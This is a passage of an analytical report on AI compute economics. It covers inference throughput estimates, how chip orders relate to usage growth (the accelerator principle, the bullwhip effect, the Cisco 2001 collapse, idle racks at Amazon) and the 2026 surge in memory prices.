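|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens in, 1,000 out | 20 billion | 5,900 | 180 billion |
| 25,000 in, 1,000 out | 6 billion | 1,800 | 156 billion |
| 128,000 in, 1,000 out | 0.5 billion | 150 | 65 billion |

Output falls 40-fold from the shortest requests to the longest, mostly because the longest contain 14 times as many tokens. The remaining factor of nearly three arises because each token takes more work to process in a long context. The model compares every token with all those before it, so the computation for this step grows with the square of the length. The cache also grows, from about 0.3 gigabytes per user for the shortest requests to about 4 gigabytes for the longest, and the chip reads all of it for each token it generates.

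By October 2026 the average coding-agent request on OpenRouter was close in length to Epoch AI's longest case. But Epoch AI treated each request as a single exchange, which leaves out the computation saved when a provider keeps the cache between an agent's steps. Its estimate for long requests is therefore probably too low for agents.

### Reasons to think the estimate is too high

The calibration runs used systems much smaller than a full rack, so the 400,000 is an extrapolation. SemiAnalysis' *AI Inference Overview* showed each B200 chip writing 255 tokens a second in July 2026 when serving DeepSeek V4 Pro with the same 8,000-token requests. Epoch AI's figure works out at about 5,600 tokens a second for each GB200 chip, which has the same kind of processor. DeepSeek's model is 1.6 times as large, the test required 75 tokens a second for each user instead of 35, and the B200s were not in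 72-chip racks. These differences all lower the B200 result, but it isn't clear that they explain a 22-fold gap.

World usage gives another reason for doubt. In May, Epoch AI cited an estimate of about 5 billion tokens a second across all providers. If that figure includes prompts, as Google's does, the chips in the table could have served it with 3 to 8 per cent of their capacity. Yet computing capacity was scarce that spring. Anthropic was cutting customers' quotas at peak hours, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that GPU rental prices had risen by about 30 per cent since the start of the year.

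Several things could explain the difference. Many chips sold by the end of 2025 weren't running yet, and others were being used for research. The most popular models may also be larger than Kimi K2.6. Epoch AI guesses that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which cost 7.5 times as much per output token, was significantly larger.

### Supply and demand over time

Epoch AI expected capacity for a model of fixed size to grow by a factor of 3.4 a year. The total arithmetic speed of the world's chips was growing at that rate and their total memory bandwidth by a factor of 4.1, and in the long run the slower of the two limits how fast capacity can grow.

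Raw arithmetic speed is a poor guide to inference performance, so *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) also accounts for memory and communication between chips. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li, 2026) finds that, by this measure, capacity for agents' work grew 4.6-fold in a year, while arithmetic speed grew only 2.6-fold. Newer chips are therefore better suited to inference than their rated arithmetic speed suggests.

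Epoch AI estimates demand at between 0.2 and 4 billion output tokens a second, extrapolating from heavy users at Meta and Apple. It put growth at about tenfold a year, citing Google's totals and the worldwide estimate, and concluded that a shortage was likely near. But Google's counts grew more slowly, 6.7-fold in a year for all its products and 4.6-fold for its API. The table shows how long demand would take to overtake supply at two rates of demand growth, if supply grows 3.4-fold a year and the supply and demand estimates apply to the same starting date.

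| Request | Low demand, growing 10 times a year | High demand, growing 10 times a year | Low demand, growing 4.6 times a year | High demand, growing 4.6 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens in | 4.3 years | 1.5 years | 15 years | 5.3 years |
| 25,000 in | 3.2 years | 5 months | 11 years | 1.3 years |
| 128,000 in | 10 months | Already short | 3 years | Already short |

If supply for agents also keeps growing 4.6-fold, demand growing at the slower rate never catches up. Most of the table is therefore too uncertain to guide chip orders, although the bottom row supports Epoch AI's view that capacity for long requests is the most likely to run short.

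Epoch AI calls all its demand figures imperfect. Nobody outside the companies knows how large the models generating today's tokens are, or whether small or large ones account for most of the growth. Price changes affected demand over the same period. Better software makes large models more useful but also lets smaller ones take over some of their work.

### How many chips a given demand needs

The estimate can be turned round to give the number of chips that a given demand requires:

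- accelerators = output tokens per second ÷ (output per chip × utilisation)

Output per chip here means tokens per second at full load, for a particular model and request length. Suppose users need 1 billion output tokens a second and their requests average 25,000 input tokens. At that length, each chip produces 1,800 tokens a second at full load. If chips run at 40 per cent of full load, each delivers 720 tokens a second, and the service needs about 1.4 million accelerators. It would need 420,000 with 8,000-token requests and about 17 million with 128,000-token requests.

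Utilisation can matter almost as much as request length. Matsuoka cites a study in which the cost of a million output tokens on identical Nvidia H100 chips ranged from $0.21 to $15.25, depending on how steadily requests arrived and how fully they occupied the chips.

Chip demand also depends on how fast serving efficiency, the output per chip, improves. If token volume quadruples each year, roughly the recent pace of Google's API, while request length and utilisation stay the same, the number of chips needed quadruples only if efficiency does not improve.

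| Accelerators needed | Now | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | Added in the third year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency constant | 1.4 million | 5.6 million | 22 million | 89 million | 67 million |
| Efficiency doubles each year | 1.4 million | 2.8 million | 5.6 million | 11 million | 5.6 million |

After three years, the higher forecast has eight times as many chips needed and twelve times as many chips added as the lower one. If tokens and efficiency both doubled each year, the service would never need more than its first 1.4 million chips. Doubling is the low end of Matsuoka's range for annual growth in underlying demand.

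### How fast efficiency improves

Evidence on efficiency points to gains both above and below a doubling each year, partly because people measure different things. In a 2026 round of MLPerf, an industry benchmark, Nvidia reported that software alone had doubled throughput on the same hardware, according to the news site The Decoder. Vendors tune their systems closely for such tests, so customers may gain less.

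New chips also generate more tokens than old ones. Matsuoka gives memory bandwidth of 3.35 terabytes a second for the H100, 8 for the B200 and 16 for Nvidia's next generation, Rubin. But a generation lasts about two years, and replacing the chips costs money. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) finds that chip performance per dollar has improved by 49 per cent a year since 2023, with almost no gain until mid-2024 and then rapid gains as buyers moved to Blackwell.

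Matsuoka assumes that the memory traffic needed per token improves by 30 per cent a year. He also considers a rate of 15 per cent, because methods for compressing the KV cache are already close to their theoretical limit.

The largest savings come from using a smaller model for the same task. Epoch AI found that the price of a token at equal performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. Part of that drop may reflect lower profit margins, but better and smaller models must account for much of it. Forecasters can't apply that rate directly to chip demand, because customers tend to spend the savings on more capable models and longer tasks.

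The choice of model also has the largest effect when use is estimated from chip supply. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) uses projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) between 2025 and 2027 to estimate how many accelerators that memory could supply and how many agents they could run. It estimates tens to hundreds of millions of agents with today's most capable models, or billions with cheaper ones.

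### Training and research

All of this concerns inference, but AI developers also use a large part of their chips to train models and run experiments. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing the five largest developers had at the end of 2025, measured in H100 equivalents, the number of H100s with the same total arithmetic speed.

| Developer | H100 equivalents, end of 2025 | Plausible range | Known or estimated division |
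|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million | About half research and training, half inference |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million | Perhaps 1 million for research and training |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million | About 60 per cent of 2025 spending on training and research |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million | Unknown |
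| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million | Unknown |

The OpenAI figure is the best supported. The company reported that its computing used 1.9 gigawatts of electric power at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) converts this into a number of chips using Nvidia's sales mix. A separate calculation from OpenAI's cloud bills gave 1.64 million, close to the 1.74 million in the table. The total for Anthropic starts from an estimate in a memo that OpenAI, a competitor, wrote for its investors. The split between uses is based on press reports, from which Epoch AI derived 2025 spending of $4.1 billion on training and research and $2.7 billion on inference.

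Google and Meta are the hardest cases because their AI laboratories share chips with the rest of the company. Epoch AI bases its figure for research at Google DeepMind on a broad line in the accounts of Google's parent company, Alphabet, that also covers staff and some costs unrelated to AI. Roughly half of Meta's computing ran the systems that choose posts and advertisements. Those systems also need accelerators, but a forecast based on chatbot and agent use misses this demand because it depends on advertising income.

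The five laboratories together had about 6 million H100 equivalents, less than 40 per cent of the roughly 16 million that Epoch AI estimates were running worldwide. Cloud customers, recommendation systems, smaller developers and models for images, biology or robotics probably used most of the rest. Little is known about how those users divided their chips between training and inference.

### Why a curve of users does not predict research

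Training a model costs the same whether a million people use it or a billion, and developers set their training budgets based on competition and available funding. Epoch AI finds that the computing used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, a trend that began more than two years before ChatGPT's release.

A forecaster who knew the size of the next flagship model would still know only a small part of the demand for research computing. Epoch AI estimates that the final training run took 9.6 per cent of OpenAI's research and training computing in 2024, with most of the rest going to experiments. The final run's share was 12.3 per cent at Z.ai and 22.6 per cent at MiniMax, both Chinese developers.

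OpenAI's accounts show how differently demand for training and inference can grow. It spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2024, including about $5 billion on research and training, and $16.3 billion in 2025, about half of it on research and training. If these figures cover the same costs, spending on research and training grew about 1.6-fold in a year and spending on inference about 4.5-fold. Applying the growth in inference to the whole 2024 bill would have produced a forecast of about $31 billion for 2025, nearly double the actual sum.

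The error could go the other way in a year when a developer expands its research faster than its customer base. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on computing in 2026, three times as much as in 2025, while its weekly users grew by about a third between February and December. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, and its spending has been growing fourfold a year. Neither total is broken down to show how much was spent on serving customers.

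AI developers' own staff also use tokens. Emberson reports in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* that OpenAI's researchers have recently been doubling their use of coding agents each month. That pace would multiply use about 4,000-fold in a year, so it can't last, but it adds to demand for chips even without new customers.

Commercial forecasters estimate demand for inference chips and training chips separately. SemiAnalysis' *Tokenomics Model*, which the firm sells to investors and companies, derives inference demand from adoption, and training demand from the development of new model designs and the returns that developers expect from them. The training estimate requires a judgement about what a handful of companies will decide, and an adoption curve doesn't help with that.

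Developers can also move chips between inference and research without buying more, because many chips can do both. When customers use more tokens, a developer can postpone experiments and move research chips to serving customers, then return them to research when use falls. A jump in token use may therefore produce no new orders for months, and orders can rise while use is flat because researchers want their chips back.

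## From installed chips to new orders

Chip orders consist of added capacity plus replacements, so they can fall while AI use is still growing, even if no buyer has made a mistake and no user has lost interest.

### Growing use and falling orders

Suppose that the capacity users need rises from 100 units to 900 over five years, and that no chip wears out.

| Year | Capacity needed | Change | Capacity added | Change |
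|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | | | |
| 2 | 300 | +200% | 200 | |
| 3 | 600 | +100% | 300 | +50% |
| 4 | 800 | +33% | 200 | −33% |
| 5 | 900 | +13% | 100 | −50% |

Chip sales fall by a third in year 4, even though users need a third more capacity. A forecaster who assumed sales grow in line with use would predict sales of 400 units, twice the actual number.

Chip orders can fall even if growth in AI use slows only a little. If the number of installed chips grows by a proportion g in one year, it has to grow by at least g/(1 + g) the next year to keep orders from falling. After a year of doubling, that means 50 per cent. When chips become more efficient, use has to grow faster to meet this threshold. If token volume quadruples while output per chip doubles, the number of installed chips doubles. If volume then grows 2.5-fold the next year and output per chip doubles again, the number of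 installed chips grows by only 25 per cent and orders halve.

If the capacity needed, y, follows a logistic curve with ceiling L, additions to capacity peak at the inflection point, where y is half of L. Capacity needed grows at a rate of k(1 − y/L), while additions grow at k(1 − 2y/L), so growth in orders slows twice as fast as growth in capacity needed.

| Share of ceiling reached | Growth rate of capacity needed | Growth rate of additions |
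|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9k | 0.8k |
| 25% | 0.75k | 0.5k |
| 50% | 0.5k | 0 |
| 75% | 0.25k | −0.5k |

Firms that sell equipment to chip factories see their sales slow even earlier, because those sales depend on growth in chip orders. On a logistic curve, chip orders rise fastest when capacity is at 21 per cent of its ceiling. All of this applies to the curve for total capacity, not the curve for users.

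### The accelerator principle

Economists call this relationship the accelerator principle, a name that has nothing to do with accelerator chips. Its usual source is Clark (1917), in *Business Acceleration and the Law of Demand*, though HET Website's *The Aftalion-Clark Accelerator* traces the idea to Thomas Nixon Carver in 1903 and Albert Aftalion in 1909. In its simplest form:

- investment = v × change in output + replacement

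Here v is the amount of equipment needed for each unit of output. The economist Murray Rothbard, who considered the principle a fallacy, illustrates it in *Man, Economy, and State with Power and Market* with a firm that needs 10 machines to make 100 units a year. If each machine lasts ten years, the firm replaces one a year. When demand rises by 20 per cent, it buys two extra machines as well as the replacement, so it buys three instead of the usual one. If demand then stays at the new level, purchases drop back to about one.

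Buyers of AI chips look ahead and in 2026 have had to wait for them, whereas the simple principle assumes that buyers don't look ahead, get new equipment at once and have no spare capacity. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said in October that its computing capacity was sold out for 2026, mostly sold out for 2027 and largely committed for 2028, according to 凤凰网's *亚马逊CEO：AI业务年化收入超250亿美元，砸2200亿美元仍无法满足需求* (2026).

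A queue delays the fall in sales and makes it steeper. If chip makers in the example can ship only 200 units a year, capacity reaches 300, 500, 700 and 900 in years 2 to 5. Shipments stay at 200 a year, although the need for additional capacity peaks in year 3. If use then levels off at 900, shipments for growth fall from 200 to zero in one year. Without the limit, they would have fallen from 300 to 200, then 100, then zero. Steady sales during a shortage are therefore weak evidence that the need for new capacity is still growing.

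### How replacement changes the path of orders

Chips eventually need replacing, which supports orders after growth slows. The table below continues the example with capacity steady at 900 from year 5. It assumes that customers bought the first 100 units in year 1 and that every chip lasts exactly four, five or six years.

| Year | Added for growth | Total orders, four-year life | Five-year life | Six-year life |
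|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 300 | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| 4 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| 5 | 100 | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| 6 | 0 | 200 | 100 | 0 |
| 7 | 0 | 300 | 200 | 100 |
| 8 | 0 | 200 | 300 | 200 |
| 9 | 0 | 200 | 200 | 300 |

If chips last four years, orders never fall below two thirds of their peak. If they last six years, orders fall to zero in year 6 and return to the peak in year 9, when owners replace the chips bought at the height of the original boom. Actual replacement orders are more spread out because owners don't retire all the chips bought in one year at the same time.

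Replacement orders are also worth less than the original orders. Epoch AI estimates that chip performance per dollar has improved by 49 per cent a year, which implies that replacing four-year-old capacity costs about a fifth of its original price, and replacing six-year-old capacity about an eleventh. The saving will be smaller if a memory shortage keeps chips expensive.

Replacing old chips can add little to orders in the next year or two, because nearly all the chips in service are new. If the world's AI computing power has grown 3.4-fold a year, the chips added four years ago provide less than 1 per cent of today's total.

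### Four, five or six years

Companies spread the cost of a chip over its useful life, which they estimate themselves. In 2025, Alphabet and Microsoft wrote off servers over up to six years and Meta over five and a half. Amazon had just shortened the life of some of its servers from six years to five, citing the pace of AI development. Matsuoka assumes four years. The investor Michael Burry argued in November 2025 that AI chips last only two or three years and that the large cloud companies were overstating their profits.

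Depreciating $100 billion of chips over six years creates an annual expense of $16.7 billion, compared with $25 billion over four years. The cash spent is the same. The choice affects reported profits, and through them investors' willingness to pay for more chips, but it doesn't determine when a company replaces its hardware. Owners can run a chip for years after writing it off or scrap it early.

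Owners have good reason to keep installed chips running. By Matsuoka's figures, an Nvidia B200 costs about $0.35 an hour in electricity and operations once its owner has paid for it. In October 2026 the spot rental price was $6.01 an hour, according to 龙 in *媒体爆料：连亚马逊云都“缺电”，数十亿英伟达芯片堆在仓库积灰*. Rents could fall by more than 90 per cent before switching the chip off saved the owner money. A Goldman Sachs trader quoted in the same article said that even the A100, which Nvidia launched in 2020, still earned a considerable rent.

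That partly supports the longer lives, but rents during a shortage are a poor guide to what a six-year-old chip earns in a normal market. Old chips also have less memory. Matsuoka calculates that storing the parameters of GLM-5.2, a large open model, takes about ten H100s but only three GB300s.

Lack of electricity can also end a chip's life while it is still profitable. When a site has no power to spare, an old chip occupies a place that a more efficient one could use. Matsuoka's rule is to replace it if:

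- new chip's work per watt × (price − full cost of the new chip) > old chip's work per watt × (price − running cost of the old chip)

Nvidia's Rubin chips do about 2.2 times as much work per watt as the H100. Suppose a unit of work has a full cost of 9 cents on a Rubin chip and a running cost of 5 cents on an H100. If the work sells for 10 cents a unit, Rubin chips earn 2.2 cents (2.2 × 1) for every 5 cents that H100s earn on the same power, so the owner keeps the H100s. At 15 cents a unit, Rubin chips earn 13.2 cents against 10 cents for the H100s, so the owner gains by replacing them.

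In a glut, the price of computing falls, so owners keep their old chips and replacement orders shrink along with orders for growth. In a shortage, high token prices favour replacement, but expensive memory raises the cost of new chips. Matsuoka expects the memory cost to matter more, so that owners would keep old chips longer. The table above assumes fixed lifetimes and leaves out these effects, so it probably makes replacement orders look more dependable than they are.

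### Why buyers order more than they use

Chip orders also swing more than the need for chips. Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang (1997), in *Information Distortion in a Supply Chain*, studied the bullwhip effect, in which small changes in customers' demand become larger changes in orders at each step back towards the manufacturer. They identified four causes: buyers revising their forecasts, ordering in batches, stocking up when prices are low, and exaggerating orders when supply is short.

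Revised forecasts can cause large swings in orders even without panic buying. Suppose a cloud company installs 100 racks of chips a month and keeps three months' supply, or 300 racks, in storage or on order. If demand rises to 110 and the company expects it to stay there, it needs a reserve of 330, so it orders 140 racks that month, 110 to install and 30 to add to the reserve. A 10 per cent rise in demand has raised orders by 40 per cent. If demand then drops back to 100, the company uses up the extra reserve and orders only 70. Longer delivery times call for larger reserves, which make the swing larger.

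Exaggerated orders do the most damage in a boom. Suppose a supplier can deliver only half of what its customers need and divides its output in proportion to their orders. A customer that needs 100 racks would get 50 if it ordered 100, so it orders 200. If every customer doubles its order, each still gets half of what it needs, but the supplier's order book grows from twice its output to four times. Duplicate orders with other suppliers inflate the total further.

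Earlier experiments by John Sterman, a management scholar at MIT, had suggested that people cause the bullwhip effect by misjudging stocks and demand. Lee and colleagues argue instead that buyers cause it by each responding rationally to delays and rationing. Hyperscalers may therefore forecast their own needs well and still place orders that don't match them.

### Cisco in 2001

Such a boom can reverse quickly, as it did for Cisco, which made much of the equipment that directs internet traffic. Its sales rose 55 per cent to $18.9 billion in the year to July 2000. Demand kept exceeding its expectations and some components were hard to get, so the company built up inventory and committed to buying more.

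Then telephone and internet companies, which had overbuilt their networks, cut their spending. On 16 April 2001 Cisco (2001) warned that quarterly revenue would be about 30 per cent below the previous quarter's $6.7 billion, and announced 8,500 job cuts. Actual sales were $4.73 billion. The company lost $2.69 billion in the quarter, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Cisco's Slide Results in $2.69-Billion Loss*.

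The loss included a charge of $2.25 billion for excess inventory and purchase commitments. Judging by Cisco's annual report for 2001, little of that stock was still useful. By the end of July, the company had put $49 million of it into products, about 2 per cent of the total. It had scrapped $105 million, sold $89 million and used $329 million of the reserve to settle commitments to suppliers. The collapse is not visible in sales for the whole financial year, which were still 18 per cent higher than the year before.

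Many commentators blame duplicate orders. They say customers facing long waits ordered the same equipment from Cisco and its competitors, then cancelled whichever order was slowest to arrive. In its report, Cisco blamed a sudden fall in demand and its own advance buying. Both explanations could be true, but Cisco's advance purchases were enough to cause a large loss even if every customer order had been genuine.

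Nvidia has made far larger commitments. *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026) reports commitments of $390 billion, part of a total of $540 billion to suppliers and customers. Nvidia's sales in the quarter that ended in October 2026 were $115.8 billion, twice as much as a year earlier. Cisco's charge equalled a third of its sales in the quarter before the fall. A charge equal to a third of Nvidia's quarterly sales would be about $39 billion, or a tenth of the $390 billion. Such a loss isn't necessarily likely, because Nvidia may be able to delay some purchases or resell what it buys, but a forecasting error would not have to be very large to cause one.

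### Idle chips and duplicate orders in 2026

The best evidence that buyers are ordering early comes from Amazon. Internal emails that Business Insider obtained describe a process called Early Rack Receipt, under which Amazon takes ownership of Nvidia racks before they reach a data centre. TechSpot's *"Dark GPUs" at Amazon show the limits of the AI buildout* (2026) reports that Amazon expected about $5 billion worth of these racks in August and roughly $3 billion worth in each later month. Some went into warehouses because the data centres lacked the electricity to run them. One Amazon team complained that it had no clear forecast of when it could install them all.

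Amazon used to pay only after installation, according to 龙, who attributes the change to fierce competition for chips. Amazon told reporters that keeping hardware near a site until power is ready is "best business practice".

Amazon's early racks would have come to about $11 billion from August to October. Even if Amazon stored all of them, they would account for only about a tenth of the $107.6 billion of data-centre revenue that Nvidia reported for roughly the same three months. Other buyers may be doing the same, but the emails don't cover them.

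Zitron (2026), in *Where're All The AI Chips?*, makes the much stronger claim that Nvidia's growth comes almost entirely from speculative purchases of chips that take years to install. He and the Guardian obtained data showing that Microsoft had about 2.2 million GPUs, which he calculates would need about 2 gigawatts of capacity. Bloomberg later reported that only about 2 of Microsoft's 12 gigawatts were centred on AI chips, although the company had repeatedly announced that it was adding gigawatts of capacity.

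These figures suggest that Microsoft has less AI capacity than its announcements implied, but they don't show how many chips it has bought and not installed. Zitron could not confirm at first that the count included chips set aside for OpenAI. Microsoft also told Bloomberg that newer AI tools need more ordinary processors, so some of the other 10 gigawatts may also serve AI. A direct test would compare chip deliveries with installations. When a reader of the investment newsletter kakashiii111, which had described huge idle inventories, asked for those data, another reader could only suggest looking at inventories and unfinished construction in company accounts.

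Jassy argues that Amazon buys servers only a few months ahead, while it has to start on buildings two years ahead. If demand disappoints, he says, it can leave the buildings empty and not buy the servers. Most server contracts run for five years and usually break even after three. This limits Amazon's losses, but it is bad for chip makers, whose largest customers could cut orders within months. The racks in warehouses also weaken his argument, because Amazon already owns them.

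Rental prices are a partial check on demand for the chips. In October a B200 rented for $6.01 an hour, 40 per cent above its January low and close to March's record of $6.11. Buyers wanted more running chips than they could get. High rents don't rule out a large stock of idle chips, however, because chips in a warehouse supply no computing and so don't bring prices down.

The market may have turned since October. In late November, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden excess of supply over the previous few weeks. That looks more like the start of a correction than anything in the October data, though rental rates could also have fallen for a few weeks because a large batch of new servers arrived.

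Evidence of duplicate orders is weaker than evidence of early ones. Amazon has paid for its racks and can't cancel them the way Cisco's customers cancelled their orders. Nvidia also decides how many chips each customer receives, and Huang said in 2024 that the company tried not to supply customers whose data centres weren't ready. Duplication could still occur if an AI developer negotiates with three cloud companies for the same computing, because all three may order chips for it and each order would look genuine to Nvidia.

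Early purchases can reduce later orders without any cancellations. Amazon expects demand to exceed its capacity through 2027. If that happens, it will need both the racks it has stored and new ones. If power becomes available faster than demand grows, Amazon can fill new data centres with stored racks and cut its purchases while the number of chips in service is still rising.

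## Memory: quantities and prices

Accelerators and the servers that house them all need memory. The number of chips predicts fairly well how many gigabytes buyers will want, but it predicts their spending poorly. In 2026, nearly all the growth in memory revenue comes from higher prices.

### How much memory an AI server needs

AI data centres use three kinds of memory. HBM holds the model's parameters and the KV caches of the users it is serving. Ordinary DRAM supports the processors that run the rest of the server. Flash, which keeps its data when the power goes off, is the memory in solid-state drives (SSDs). Data centres use these for documents, training data and, increasingly, KV caches that a user may need again later.

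Nvidia's specifications show how quickly HBM per accelerator has grown.

| Accelerator | On sale from | HBM |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | 2022 | 80 GB |
| H200 | 2024 | 141 GB |
| B200 | 2024 | about 190 GB |
| B300 | 2025 | 288 GB |
| Rubin | 2026 | up to 288 GB |

Memory per accelerator rose 3.6-fold in three years and then stopped growing, although Rubin's memory, HBM4, is much faster. The amount may even fall. *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会* (董, 2026) cites press reports that Nvidia has moved some HBM4 stacks from twelve layers of DRAM to eight. SK Hynix told investors that its customers were trying to build more accelerators from a limited supply. If HBM limits production, stacks a third smaller allow 50 per cent more accelerators. Memory per accelerator therefore depends partly on the shortage, so a forecaster can't treat it as a constant.

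The basic formula for DRAM of all kinds is:

- DRAM needed = accelerators × (HBM each + server DRAM per accelerator) + DRAM in other servers

A Rubin rack has 72 accelerators and 36 ordinary processors, and each processor has up to 1.5 terabytes of DRAM. That makes up to 54 terabytes per rack, or 750 gigabytes per accelerator, about three times as much as in the B300 rack. The table shows what one million Rubin accelerators need. A petabyte is a million gigabytes.

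| | Per accelerator | One million accelerators | Ordinary DRAM the same wafers could produce |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM | 288 GB | 288 petabytes | 864 petabytes |
| Server DRAM | 750 GB | 750 petabytes | 750 petabytes |
| Total | 1,038 GB | 1,038 petabytes | 1,614 petabytes |

The last column matters because HBM uses much more factory capacity than ordinary DRAM. Makers produce both on wafers, thin discs of silicon, and Micron says that HBM takes more than three times as much wafer capacity per bit, according to S&P Global (2026). That ratio rises with each generation of HBM. In the example, HBM makes up 28 per cent of the gigabytes but 54 per cent of the wafer capacity. A maker that moves a tenth of its wafers from ordinary DRAM to HBM ships nearly 7 per cent fewer bits, because it loses 10 per cent of its former output and gains back about 3 per cent as HBM.

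The formula's last term is the hardest to estimate. Much of what AI agents do, such as running programs, happens on general-purpose servers. TrendForce, a Taiwanese firm that tracks memory prices, reports in *Price Rally Drives 4Q25 DRAM Revenue Up 29.4%* (2026) that the shift from training to inference led cloud companies to buy more of these servers as well as more AI servers. A forecast based on accelerators alone will miss this demand, and nobody publishes a reliable ratio of general-purpose servers to accelerators for estimating it.

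Flash has no fixed ratio either, because operators choose how much storage to attach to a rack. Micron expected data centres to account for more than half of the bits demanded in both DRAM and flash for the first time in 2026 (*Fiscal Q2 2026 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks*, 2026). The rest goes into phones, laptops, cars and other products whose sales have little to do with AI use.

### Price and volume in 2026

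IT之家's *WSTS预测：2026年全球半导体市场规模达1.8万亿美元* (2026) reports the December WSTS forecast that memory sales will rise 344.8 per cent in 2026 to $1.02 trillion, about 4.4 times their 2025 level. Bits shipped have grown far less. SK Hynix expects industry volume in 2027 to grow by a mid-20s percentage for DRAM and a high-teens percentage for flash, and describes both rates as similar to 2026's.

| | Growth in sales, 2026 | Growth in bits | Implied growth in average price per bit |
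|---|---|---|---|
| DRAM (Gartner, August) | 3.5 times | 1.25 times | 2.8 times |
| Flash (Gartner, August) | 4.7 times | 1.18 times | 4.0 times |
| All memory (WSTS, December) | 4.4 times | about 1.22 times | 3.6 times |

At 2025 prices, the additional bits would have added about $50 billion to sales. Sales are forecast to rise by $790 billion, so about 94 per cent of the increase depends on higher prices. Part of the rise in average price comes from a shift towards more expensive products such as server memory, but this shift can't explain a price per bit 3.6 times as high.

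The split between quantities and prices has changed over the year. The table combines TrendForce's market forecasts with results from two memory makers, all shown as changes from the previous quarter. The forecasts cover contract prices, which large buyers negotiate with makers, usually every quarter.

| Period in 2026 | DRAM bits shipped | DRAM price |
|---|---|---|
| January to March, market forecast | | Up 90 to 95% |
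| March to May, Micron | Up by a low single-digit percentage | Up by a percentage in the low 60s |
| July to September, SK Hynix | Up about 10% | Up by a percentage in the high 20s |
| October to December | Up about 25% (SK Hynix's forecast) | Up 10 to 15% (market forecast) |

The first row comes from TrendForce's *Memory Price Outlook for 1Q26 Sharply Upgraded* (2026), Micron's results come from theCUBE Research's *Forecasting the AI bubble*, and the last price forecast comes from Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026). If SK Hynix meets its forecast, its volume will grow faster than market prices in the last quarter of the year. This normally happens as a price boom matures and new capacity starts producing.

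High prices have made memory very profitable. Micron's revenue for June to August was $54.2 billion, nearly five times as much as a year earlier, and its gross margin was 87 per cent (Evertiq, *Memory boom*, 2026). SK Hynix kept 80 per cent of its third-quarter revenue as operating profit (Nam, *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil*, 2026). With the same volume and costs, it would break even if its prices fell by 80 per cent. Production costs would therefore do little to stop prices falling until they had lost most of their value.

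Ordinary DRAM has also caught up with HBM in price. I-Connect007's *Higher DDR5 Profitability Intensifies Capacity Crowding, Strengthening HBM3e Pricing Momentum in 2026* reports that the previous generation of HBM used to cost four to five times as much as DDR5, the standard server memory, and that TrendForce expected it to cost one to two times as much by the end of 2026. EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026) gives TrendForce's price range for HBM4 in 2027 as $3 to $5.50 per gigabit, or $24 to $44 per gigabyte. Traders were paying about $30 per gigabyte for DDR5 chips in late November.

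At equal prices per gigabyte, a wafer of ordinary DRAM earns three times as much as a wafer of HBM. This strengthens makers' position in HBM price negotiations, because they can threaten to switch production to ordinary DRAM. Micron has already sold most of its 2027 HBM at much higher prices, according to *마이크론, 4분기 매출 73조…1년 새 4.8배 '사상 최대'* (박, 2026).

At these prices, the HBM for one Rubin accelerator in the worked example would cost between $6,900 and $12,700. The 750 gigabytes of server DRAM would cost about $22,600 at the November price for DDR5, though Rubin racks use a different, low-power type and large buyers probably pay less. Even a forecaster who knew exactly how many accelerators would ship could be wrong about memory spending by a factor of two.

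Memory also competes with other equipment for the same budgets. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimated in August that DRAM and flash would take 47 per cent of the big cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68 per cent in 2027, while total spending grew by half. For every $100 these companies spend in 2026, $53 would go on everything except memory. In 2027 they would spend $150, of which $48 would go on everything else. That is a 9 per cent cut in a year when they plan to install many more accelerators, so the 68 per cent is probably too high. TrendForce has since lowered its forecasts of memory revenue.

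### Why a small shortage can triple prices

Memory makers can ship more bits by building factories, which takes at least two years, or by upgrading existing ones to fit more bits on each wafer, which is quicker. Samsung's latest DRAM process yields about 70 per cent more bits per wafer than its process from two generations earlier, according to Patel, Wang and Xie (2026) in *Memory Mania*. But output drops at first while engineers reduce the number of faulty chips, and each upgrade has become harder. DRAM density has only doubled in the past decade, whereas it rose a hundredfold per decade when progress was fastest.

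AI buyers can't easily buy less memory. An accelerator without HBM doesn't work, and a company that has paid for land, power and accelerators loses more by leaving a rack idle than by overpaying for its memory. Phone and laptop makers have more choice because they can sell the same number of devices with less storage in each, and TrendForce expects many to do so in 2027.

With supply fixed, the price has to rise until buyers want no more than makers can ship. If e is the size of the price elasticity of demand, as before, then:

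- new price ÷ old price = (bits wanted at the old price ÷ bits available)^(1/e)

| Elasticity | Price change if buyers want 20% more than makers can ship | Price change if that excess demand then disappears |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | Up 3.4 times | Down 70% |
| 0.5 | Up 1.4 times | Down 31% |
| 1.0 | Up 1.2 times | Down 17% |

Nobody has a reliable estimate of the elasticity of memory demand in 2026. Patel and colleagues call demand elastic but say this is always disputed. If the short-run elasticity is about 0.15, a shortage of only 21 per cent would explain the whole 3.6-fold rise in price. By the same arithmetic, a modest surplus could undo most of the increase without any collapse in AI use.

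The gap between supply and demand is also hard to observe. SK Hynix says customers want more than twice as much HBM as it can supply, but buyers who expect rationing have good reason to ask for more than they need.

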